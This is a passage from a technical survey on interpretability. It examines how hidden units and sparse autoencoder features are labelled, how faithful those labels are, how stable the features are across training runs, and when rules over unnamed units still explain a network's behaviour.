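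Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For each filter, raters saw 15 images with its most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test covered only filters for which raters had already accepted a human-written description.

| Layer of the network | Filters in the test | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
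|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Third convolutional | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fifth convolutional | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, 71% of 194 filters is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, partly because the image collection had few names for simple colours and textures. A filter that responds to something outside the collection cannot get the right name. For example, one filter that people described as "windows" received the label "chequered".

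Padalkar and colleagues adapted the idea to label the filters in NeSyFOLD's rules. For each filter, they take the images with the strongest overall response and keep only the regions where the filter responds. They calculate how much of those regions each annotated concept fills, add up each concept's results across the images and rescale the totals to sum to 1. The filter gets the names of all concepts whose scores are within a set margin of the highest. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets, door". A rule about filters 54 and 3 can then become "bathroom if bathtub and not bed", with any exceptions listed separately.

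Padalkar and colleagues call their score intersection over union, but they divide the intersection by the size of the filter's region alone, so objects that a filter misses don't lower its score. A filter that responds to every bathtub and one that responds to only a tenth of them can both score perfectly for "bathtub".

The names also come from only the images with the strongest responses, while the predicate is true whenever the response exceeds NeSyFOLD's threshold. If a filter's responses followed a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, about 54% of images would exceed that threshold, and a name taken from a handful of them would have to fit them all.

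### Searching two million concepts

Concept induction looks for a description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used it to label 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. The candidate names came from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

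For each neuron, they took 1,370 photographs with lists of the objects in them. Positive examples activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples to at most 20%. For neuron 1, whose maximum was 10.90, the limits were 8.72 and 2.18. The search then looked for a class, or two classes joined by "and", with high coverage:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) / all images in the two sets

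The best candidate for neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Every active neuron got a label with a coverage above 0.96. But coverage can be misleading when positive examples are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 images strongly activate a neuron, a concept that appears in none of the 1,000 images has a coverage of 0.99.

Dalal and colleagues tested each neuron's label on new photographs from a Google image search. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of the photographs found by searching for it activated the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 photographs (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the photographs found with other labels. Of the 64 neurons, 14 never became active, and 20 of the other 50 had their labels confirmed.

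They then used photographs they had set aside to test whether each of the 20 neurons responded more strongly to its own concept than to the others. The Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the activations, found a significant difference for every neuron except the one labelled "building". Such a test can detect a difference too small to make the label useful. Neuron 18, labelled "slope", passed with an average activation of 1.59 for slopes and 1.37 for everything else.

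The paper also seems to count a neuron as "activated" at a lower level than its own definition requires. Under that definition, a photograph activates neuron 1 only if the neuron reaches 8.72. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk photographs in the second test had done so, as reported, the average activation would be at least 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. The reported median is exactly zero wherever fewer than half of the photographs activated a neuron, so the researchers probably counted any activation above zero. If so, a confirmed label would show only that the neuron usually responds at least slightly to its concept.

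*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared concept induction with two other ways to label the same neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with words from a list of 20,000 common English words. GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and named what set the two groups of images apart. The last three columns of the table below are averages over the confirmed labels, calculated from the published results. The final column shows the labels' fidelity on a set of photographs of which half match the label, so guessing would give 50%.

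| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Active on matching photographs | Active on other photographs | Label fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 93% | 56% | 68% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 94% | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 92% | 49% | 71% |

By this measure, the methods are about equally good, and none comes close to 90%. If three labels were each right 68% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right on only 31% of photographs. If 5% of photographs showed the concept, only about 8% of the photographs that activated an average neuron from the first row would show it.

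Dalal and colleagues favour concept induction, partly because it produces more distinct labels. Distinct labels help in a rule because a reader can't tell apart two units that are both labelled "street scene". But GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, and the paper may undercount them. It reports 25 of 27 as statistically significant, but one of the two failures has a test statistic of −2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the printed 0.164. However, many of GPT-4's labels, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", are names of the classes the network predicts, so a rule that used them would be circular, as in "if bathroom, then bathroom".

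### Labels that hold on one data set only

The new photographs also show how poorly a label can transfer. On the images used to find them, all 50 labels looked nearly perfect.

| Neuron | Label | Coverage on the original images | Active on new matching photographs | Active on other new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 0.990 | 6% | 13% |
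| 46 | casserole | 0.999 | 45% | 36% |
| 60 | paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1% |

Neurons 6 and 20 responded less often to their supposed concepts than to other things. One likely reason is that the search covered two million candidates, and some will separate the two sets of images by coincidence, especially with few positive examples. Objects also occur together, so a neuron that responds to kitchens can be named after any object that appears in one collection's kitchens.

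Some failures may be due to the new images rather than the labels. Dalal and colleagues found that many of the crosswalk images that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, and one showed a crosswalk sign but not the ground. Even so, an auditor could not have predicted from coverage which 20 of the 50 labels would pass.

### Descriptions written by language models

Sparse autoencoders can produce tens of thousands of features or more, far too many to label by hand. Researchers usually collect texts that activate a feature, ask a language model what the texts have in common, and check whether another model can use that description to predict the feature's activity on new text.

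*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments to this procedure. One language model proposes four descriptions of a feature from the ten texts that activate it most. Another writes new text that should activate the feature if a description is right. The researchers run this text through the network, and depending on the result, the system accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tests it again with different text.

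Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature in Qwen3-4b, a small language model, as a detector of negative contractions with "n't". In tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and SAGE narrowed the description to "can't". Strongly activating texts alone could not have exposed the error, because "can't" fits both descriptions.

Han and colleagues compared the two systems on ten features from each of four layers in three language models, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions in both. Averaged over the 12 layers, the score for generating text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the score for predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. A description can score well on the first measure and still be too narrow. For example, if a feature responds to both "can't" and "cannot", a description that mentions only "can't"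 will still produce text that activates it. The prediction score is affected by descriptions that are too narrow and by ones that are too broad, and the paper doesn't separate the two errors.

A poor score can also result from the feature itself. A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts with the concept that activate it. This share can be high or low even when the description fits every activating text.

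Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many activated it. They tested 2,061 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, meaning they activated on at most half of the similar texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower.

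People who didn't know where the texts came from compared the new ones with the originals to check that they were similar. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

The 6% may be too low for the autoencoder as a whole, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when they shortened the text, which together made up 79% of the sample. They also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, possibly because larger autoencoders learn more specialised features, and a "maths" feature may stay off when an "algebra" feature is on.

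Low sensitivity is particularly misleading when a rule contains "not". Suppose a rule is "if not harmful request, then answer", and the feature behind the label detects only a fifth of harmful requests. When the feature misses a harmful request, a reader would wrongly conclude that the network had classified it as harmless.

Descriptions based on activating texts also leave out what a feature does once it is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to calculate which words each feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten words were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few words. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting layers of the model.

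They also switched features off and measured the change in the score of each feature's top associated word. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the semantic feature had a larger effect than a comparable feature that had failed the test. Some features that failed may still be useful because they affect where the model directs its attention instead of promoting particular words. A label such as "texts about cooking" would not describe that effect.

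### Masking words to ground a predicate

Geng and colleagues label NEUROLOGIC's predicates by experiment too. They take a tweet for which a predicate is true, hide one word and run the network again. If the predicate becomes false, they count the word as a cause. They then record the word's position, such as at the start or end of the sentence or after the verb. A label is a list of these patterns, for example "'sad' at the end".

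Each pattern gets a score:

score = log((N + 1)/(d + 1)) × (flips / occurrences)

N is the number of tweets, d is the number that contain the word, and "flips" is the number of times hiding the word turned the predicate off. The logarithm favours rare words. If "sad" appears in 50 of 5,000 tweets and "the" in 2,500, and both have the same flip rate, "sad" scores more than six times as high.

NEUROLOGIC keeps patterns that score at least 0.03, which is a low threshold. With these figures, "sad" would pass even if hiding it turned the predicate off in only one of 27 cases. Some published labels rest on very few cases. For example, the best unit for joy in the last layer has the patterns "laughter" and "hilarious" after the subject. Hiding "laughter" turned the unit off in two cases, and hiding "hilarious" turned it off in one.

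Counts are likely to be low when a tweet contains several clues. If a tweet includes both "sad" and "depressed", hiding only one of them may leave the predicate true, and the test will then miss both. The test also doesn't check whether adding "sad" to a neutral tweet turns the predicate on. The patterns may also fail to distinguish units. In layer 2, the five units with the highest purity all have the same five patterns, including "it" at the start and "that" after the verb.

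The labels become easier to understand in later layers. For the main sadness rule, the patterns in layers 1 and 2 are mostly common words such as "the" and "I". Words such as "sad" and "depression" appear more often in layers 3 and 4, and the patterns in layer 6 are almost all words about sadness, loss or anxiety.

Geng and colleagues evaluated the labels by using the grounded words to detect sad tweets. The grounded words achieved an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a general dictionary of emotional words. An F1 of about 0.5 could mean that the words detect half of the sad tweets and that half of the tweets they flag are sad.

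The ungrounded rules from layer 6 had an accuracy of 80.58%, but that figure covers all four emotions and can't be compared directly with the F1 score, which covers only sadness. If a quarter of the tweets were sad and every error involved sadness, the ungrounded rules' F1 for sadness could be as low as 0.37. If the errors were spread evenly, it would be about 0.8. Much is probably lost when words replace activations, but measuring the loss would require an F1 score for the ungrounded sadness rule.

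The comparison with EmoLex measures how well the words identify the emotion that people assigned to a tweet, not how well they match the predicate, so it does not test label fidelity either. The grounded words also had an advantage because they came from the same kind of tweets as the test, while EmoLex is a general dictionary. A direct test would count how often the patterns are present when the unit is on and absent when it is off.

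### Units that respond to several things

All four procedures have difficulty with units that lack a single meaning. Sawant and Krejčí attribute such units to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and so spreads each feature over several of them. Bau and colleagues found one filter that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white oval objects and jets.

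Giving such a unit only its best name hides part of what it does. If half of a filter's activations come from horses and half from dogs, the label "horse" is wrong half the time the filter is on. The label "horse or dog" covers both, but a reader can't tell which animal the network detected. NeSyFOLD's margin controls this choice. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.05 would give the name "cabinets", 0.1 would add "door" and 0.4 would add "drawer", although the filter stays the same.

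Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures but don't always succeed. SAGE found a feature that responds strongly to "terrestrial" and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. Because SAGE tests several descriptions at once, it can report both meanings.

The opposite problem occurs when no single unit represents a concept. Neuron 60 responded to none of the new photographs of paper towels and jars. Yet a classifier that Dalal and colleagues trained on all 64 activations recognised paper towels with 92% accuracy. A linear classifier reached 97.5% for casseroles, although the neuron labelled "casserole" responded to fewer than half of the photographs.

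Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They rotated the coordinates of a layer with 256 filters, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a coordinate fell by 80%. Such a rotation loses no information, and an adjusted next layer can compute exactly the same answers, so the network's answers did not depend on having units that people could name.

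Learned combinations of units can be easier to name than random ones. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns such combinations, called directions, and labels them using Network Dissection with the same 0.04 threshold. In one image network, 407 of 512 directions passed. Finding useful combinations requires a guided search, because even the 64 neurons that Dalal and colleagues studied form about 18 billion billion possible groups.

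## Whether rules over unnamed units explain anything

A rule such as "if u17 and not u4, then street" can match a network closely even when nobody has found a good label for u17 or u4. Such a rule is not symbolic knowledge by Ciatto and colleagues' standard, yet network A's rule was exact before anyone had interpreted its units.

### What an unnamed unit lacks

A latent unit can have three things:

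- a definite set of inputs that activate it, once someone has chosen a threshold
- a causal role, meaning that changing the unit can change the network's output
- a label that tells a person what the unit stands for

In network A, h2 has all of them. Only the input (1, 1) activates it, and switching it on forces the output to 0. A suitable label is "both inputs are on", and deleting that label doesn't change the network.

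A unit can have activating inputs but lack a causal role or a simple, accurate label. The gender neuron that Sutter and colleagues imagined has activating inputs and an obvious label, but no causal role. A filter that responds to both horses and dogs has activating inputs and probably a causal role, but no simple label fits it. A label can also be wrong. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the unit labelled "red light" responds to pedestrians.

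An unnamed unit lacks only a label, but the reader may still not know which inputs activate it. For an image filter, there are far too many to list. Finding out whether the filter is on for a particular image requires running the network, so the case against unnamed rules is much stronger for people who have only the printed rules.

### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives the best-known argument that symbols need something outside themselves to have meaning. Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more unfamiliar symbols, never to a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, using what they know about the world and about languages, but Harnad thinks no one could learn a first language this way.

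A list of rules over hidden units looks much like this dictionary. It links u17 to u4 and to the answer "street", but not to anything in a photograph. The class names help the reader somewhat, but they show only which answer a unit counts towards.

Harnad himself, however, asked whether symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, without borrowing their meaning from human interpreters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed this criticism only at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. An extracted rule has to be useful to a reader, whether or not it means anything to the network.

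Harnad's solution also gives some support to unnamed rules. He proposes that learned detectors pick out the features that distinguish a category, such as horses, from everything else, and he considers neural networks a natural candidate for these detectors. The name attached to a detector's output is "usually arbitrary". In these terms, the encoder is the detector and "u17" is an arbitrary name for one of its outputs. Replacing "u17" with "car" would make the rule easier to read, but the connection to photographs would still come from the encoder.

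A reader who has the rules but not the encoder is like the dictionary user. A layered program such as xDNN(ASP) avoids this problem differently, because its definitions eventually lead back to the network's inputs.

### Checking and contesting a decision

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and gives the reason as "u17 was on and u4 was off". The applicant cannot tell whether this is true, relevant or lawful. If the bank could correctly label u17 "several missed payments", the applicant could check that reason against the record and dispute it.

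The bank could connect u17 to the application form without giving the unit a label. It could change one entry at a time and report that u17 switches off when the number of missed payments falls from three to two. An applicant who had missed only two payments could then contest the decision. If the bank instead mislabelled u17 as "unstable income", the applicant would waste time defending the wrong part of the application.

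For this purpose, then, a rule over unnamed units must also be grounded in the inputs, and a label is only one way to report that grounding.

How much a rule explains also depends on who receives it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to describe the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make falsifiable predictions. None of these four requirements calls for a label, and "h1 and not h2" meets them all as an explanation of network A's output unit. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect a good explanation to help the listener understand what happened. An engineer who can run the encoder may learn a lot from "u17 and not u4", but the same rule tells a loan applicant nothing.

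### What people can do with unnamed rules

Measuring a rule's fidelity, testing it by intervention and proving it all work without labels.

Debugging can also start before anyone names the units. Suppose a network makes 40 errors on 1,000 images. Unit u17 is on for 90 of the images, including 30 that the network gets wrong. The error rate is 33% when u17 is on and about 1% when it is off. Sending those 90 images to a person would catch three quarters of the errors, even if nobody knew what u17 detected. To fix the cause, an engineer would have to find out what the 90 images have in common.

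Rules over unnamed units can show what changed between two versions of a network that share an encoder. If retraining the upper layers changes the rule for "street" from "u17 and not u4" to "u17", u4 no longer blocks that answer.

Editing is more limited. An engineer can switch off an unnamed unit and measure the effect, but to remove a particular behaviour, the engineer must know which units produce it.

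Example inputs can often replace a unit's label. They should be a random sample of the inputs that activate the unit, because those that activate it most strongly can be misleading, as they were with the feature for "can't". If 20 random activating images all show a bathtub, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of activating images do. The reader also needs images that do not activate the unit, to check whether some of them show bathtubs too.

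### Concepts that nobody listed in advance

A concept bottleneck model can use only the concepts its designers thought of, which is a problem when the aim is to find out what a network has learned that people did not expect.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this point to explain why sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. The autoencoders did badly when researchers specified a concept beforehand. On 113 text classification tasks, for example, classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. To make a model write about a chosen concept, prompting and further training both worked better than increasing a sparse feature.

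The successes that Peng and colleagues describe come from tasks where researchers didn't know in advance which concept to look for. In one case, a language model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. A researcher who tested only a list of expected concepts could easily have missed that feature.

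Another project looked for what makes people click on news headlines. It had three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that predict how many clicks a headline gets.
3. Ask a language model to describe each selected feature.

The descriptions became hypotheses, such as "headlines about this topic get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

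These results support labeling features later, but they do not show that people can do without labels. The selection in step 2 used unnamed features, but every feature had a description before anyone used it as a hypothesis. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher could not have specified the right concept in advance. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise. The stronger claim, that networks contain useful concepts people have no words for, needs other evidence.

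Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does little harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check its description against the headlines and then ignore the feature. This is true for studying headlines, but explaining the network requires a description that matches the feature, and a hypothesis about clicks can be correct even if the description does not match.

An experiment could test how much labels matter. One group would receive a rule with its units labeled, and another would receive the same rule with example inputs for each unit instead of labels. Both would then predict the network's answers on new inputs. If the second group did as well as the first, the labels would be convenient but not necessary for prediction, at least for those units and those people.

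### Symbols from a frozen video encoder

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to extract symbols from a video model without giving them any meaning in advance. The model, V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. Liu kept its encoder fixed and trained a small second network with a codebook of eight vectors. The encoder turns each clip into 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch over two frames. The second network assigns each vector to the nearest codebook entry, and the most common entry becomes the clip's symbol. Neither network receives category names.

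Training used 48 clips of five activities, and the codebook used five of its eight symbols. Liu then compared the symbols for pairs of activities. There were about ten clips of each activity, so 10% in this table is roughly one clip. The last column gives the result of a chi-squared test that counts each clip once.

| Comparison | Symbols for the first activity | Symbols for the second activity | Published p-value | p-value with ten clips each |
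|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 5 (100%) | 5 (90%), 4 (10%) | 0.00012 | about 0.3 |
| High jump and kite flying | 5 (100%) | 5 (90%), 4 (10%) | 0.00012 | about 0.3 |
| Archery and marching | 5 (100%) | 5 (70%), 4 (20%), 3 (10%) | below 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.17 |

Liu reports that all three differences are highly significant, but acknowledges that the tests treated parts of the same clip as independent. A standard chi-squared test gives the published p-value of 0.00012 if each of ten clips is counted 16 times, and Liu sampled 16 frames per clip. Counting each clip once leaves no significant difference. If the true shares were 100% and 90%, it would take about 60 clips of each activity to detect the difference reliably at the usual 5% level.

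The controls don't solve this. Liu passed 30 random-noise inputs through the system and found no link between symbols and categories. This shows how the codebook treats noise, but not how often ten real clips would differ from ten others by chance. Shuffling the category names among the real clips would test that, but Liu leaves it to future work. Liu also ran the same clip 20 times and always got the same symbol, but points out that this was guaranteed because nothing in the system is random.

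Even a real difference would not show what the symbols mean, because archery and bowling clips differ in their backgrounds as well as in how people hold the equipment. Symbol 5 is also the most common symbol for every activity, so a rule that tested for it would hardly separate the activities.

The design is still useful because it shows how to look for a link between a symbol and the world before naming the symbol. Liu says that symbol 5 has no meaning of its own and that any meaning has to come from the conditions that produce the symbol. The experiment was too small to establish such a link.

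### Many sets of units can fit the same data

The strongest objection to rules over unnamed units is that the units may be arbitrary. If another set of units fits the data equally well, a rule over the first set may reflect the researcher's method more than the network. Labels give people some independent way to choose between the sets.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A "disentangled" representation has a separate unit for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's size or brightness. They showed that learning one from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumptions about the model and the data.

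A small example shows why. Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new units:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

w₁ and w₂ are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A program that draws images from z₁ and z₂ could draw the same images from w₁ and w₂, since it can convert one pair into the other. Nobody can tell from unlabelled images, however many there are, which pair is right. Yet changing size alone changes both w₁ and w₂. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about the general proof, that a representation that separates the factors of one model must mix those of the other.

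The choice of pair affects how simple a rule is. "If z₁ is above 0, then class 1" compares one value with a threshold. In terms of w₁ and w₂, the same rule becomes "if w₁ + w₂ is above 0, then class 1", which no finite list of thresholds on w₁ and w₂ separately can reproduce exactly.

Locatello and colleagues also trained many models and could not identify the well-disentangled ones without supervision. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

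This result applies less to a network's own neurons than to features that researchers learn from its activations afterwards. A trained network has one set of neurons, and the activation function works on each of them separately. The fact that network B solves XOR with different hidden units is no reason to doubt a rule about network A's. Sparse autoencoder features come from a second network, and two researchers can get different features from the same activations, so it is less clear that a rule over such features refers to real entities inside the model, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

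### Features that change with the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders add the assumption that only a few features are active at once, which can settle the choice between z and w. If only z₁ is active, with a strength of 1, the mixed units need a strength of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the separate units.

But the same penalty can also favour mixtures. If two factors always occur together, each with a strength of 1, representing them with separate units takes a total strength of 2, while a single unit for the combination takes only 1.41.

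*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because then a blue square needs only one active feature instead of two.

The number of conditions in a rule over these features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, even when the network and its behaviour stay the same. A rule for blue squares needs two conditions with the small autoencoder and one with the large, while a rule for everything blue needs one with the small and three with the large.

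Leask and colleagues found both kinds of change in practice. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others increased it, because they duplicated what was already there. They then trained another autoencoder to break features into parts. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

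The amount of text an autoencoder encodes at once also matters. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several autoencoders of the same size on the same language model and the same text. One encoded each token, a word or part of a word, separately. Another encoded the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 features at random from each and checked whether the texts that activated a feature most strongly shared a concept beyond surface details such as punctuation. This was true of 17.2% of the token features and 34.8% of the passage features.

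The features an autoencoder learns depend even on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model. Runs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. If a rule used three such features and each had an independent 30% chance of reappearing, all three would reappear in only about 3% of new runs.

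### Which features reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one run had a similar feature in about 75% of the other 95 runs.

Individual features varied widely around this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs, and the remaining 38% fell in between. A rule that used only stable features would have a good chance of carrying over to a new run.

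These figures might be lower with a stricter test of similarity or with different training data. Two features counted as similar if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Features 45 degrees apart are far closer than chance would put them in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but they are not identical. All the runs also used the same data in the same order, so a researcher who trained an autoencoder on other text might recover fewer of the features.

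The unstable features seem to matter less. In a test of causal role that needed no labels, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of features and measured how well the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations and how well GPT-2 could still predict the next token. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still hurt both measures much more.

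Unstable features also share some structure across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible reason with artificial data that had 100 known features. Eighty had independent directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the autoencoders partly recovered the plane itself. The unstable features in GPT-2 also fell mostly within a region that was similar from run to run. A hidden predicate that tested activity across such a region might therefore be more reproducible than one that tested a single feature, though Gerasimov and colleagues did not extract rules.

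Researchers can make features more stable, but this sometimes makes the autoencoder less accurate. In an older type of autoencoder, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. A better option may be to train several autoencoders, pool their features and keep the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, these combined autoencoders were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

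As one control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of its features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still get high scores. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Reappearance across runs is better evidence, but not proof, since every run could share the same bias.

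### A statistical test for unnamed features

An autoencoder with many features will also produce false positives. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link with some outcome, and none is actually linked to it, about 1,600 will still pass a significance test at the 5% level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features. The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and the 512 most active features from one layer of a small language model, Pythia-70M. The method works as follows:

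1. Create a copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the sentiment labels.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all the features and all the copies.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of the original's weight.
4. Keep the features whose difference exceeds a threshold.

A feature that adds no information about sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many won by the same margin through luck. In Enkhbayar's test, 129 features beat their copies by at least the threshold of 0.158. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, no more than 11 features could have lost by that margin.

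The study lists the selected features only by number. Feature 8905 came first, and no step required knowing what it stood for. A researcher could use the same test to choose units for an unnamed rule.

Some of Enkhbayar's conclusions go too far. Enkhbayar describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can be rejected because its signal is weak or because it tracks something unrelated to sentiment, such as grammar. Enkhbayar also calls features that scored clearly lower than their copies misleading, although some useless features would be expected to score lower by chance. The method's guarantee is only approximate here, because the copies are generated as if the features had bell-shaped distributions, while sparse features are often exactly zero.

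The test also links features to the sentiment people assigned to the reviews, not to the model's behavior. For rule extraction, the labels in step 2 should be the network's own answers. Even then, a feature could predict an answer without causing it, so the selected features would still need an intervention test.

### When units need a meaning

How much meaning the units need depends on what people want to do with the rules.

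| Purpose | What the units need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a rule that an expert has written | A meaning before training, and a check afterwards | The rule refers to particular concepts, and training can attach them to the wrong units |
| Let a specialist correct a unit's value | A meaning before use | The specialist has to know what the correct value is |
| Explain or contest a decision | Grounding before the explanation reaches the person | The person needs facts that they can check |
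| Look for a forbidden feature | Grounding after extraction | The auditor has to connect the units to the feature |
| Discover unexpected concepts | Grounding after extraction | A fixed list of concepts would exclude the unexpected ones |
| Predict outputs, flag likely errors or prove a rule | No meaning | A computer can evaluate the units directly |
| Test a unit's causal role | No meaning | The researcher only has to change the unit and observe the output |
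| Compare rules across autoencoders | No meaning, but a way to match the units | Feature 17 in one run may have no counterpart in another |

Grounding can be a set of example inputs or a list of the changes that switch a unit on and off. A short label helps people discuss or remember the rule, but it should come with its own fidelity score.

Anyone who publishes rules over sparse autoencoder features also has to publish the autoencoder, because nobody can evaluate "feature 8905 is on" without it. They should also report how often each feature in the rules reappears in other runs.
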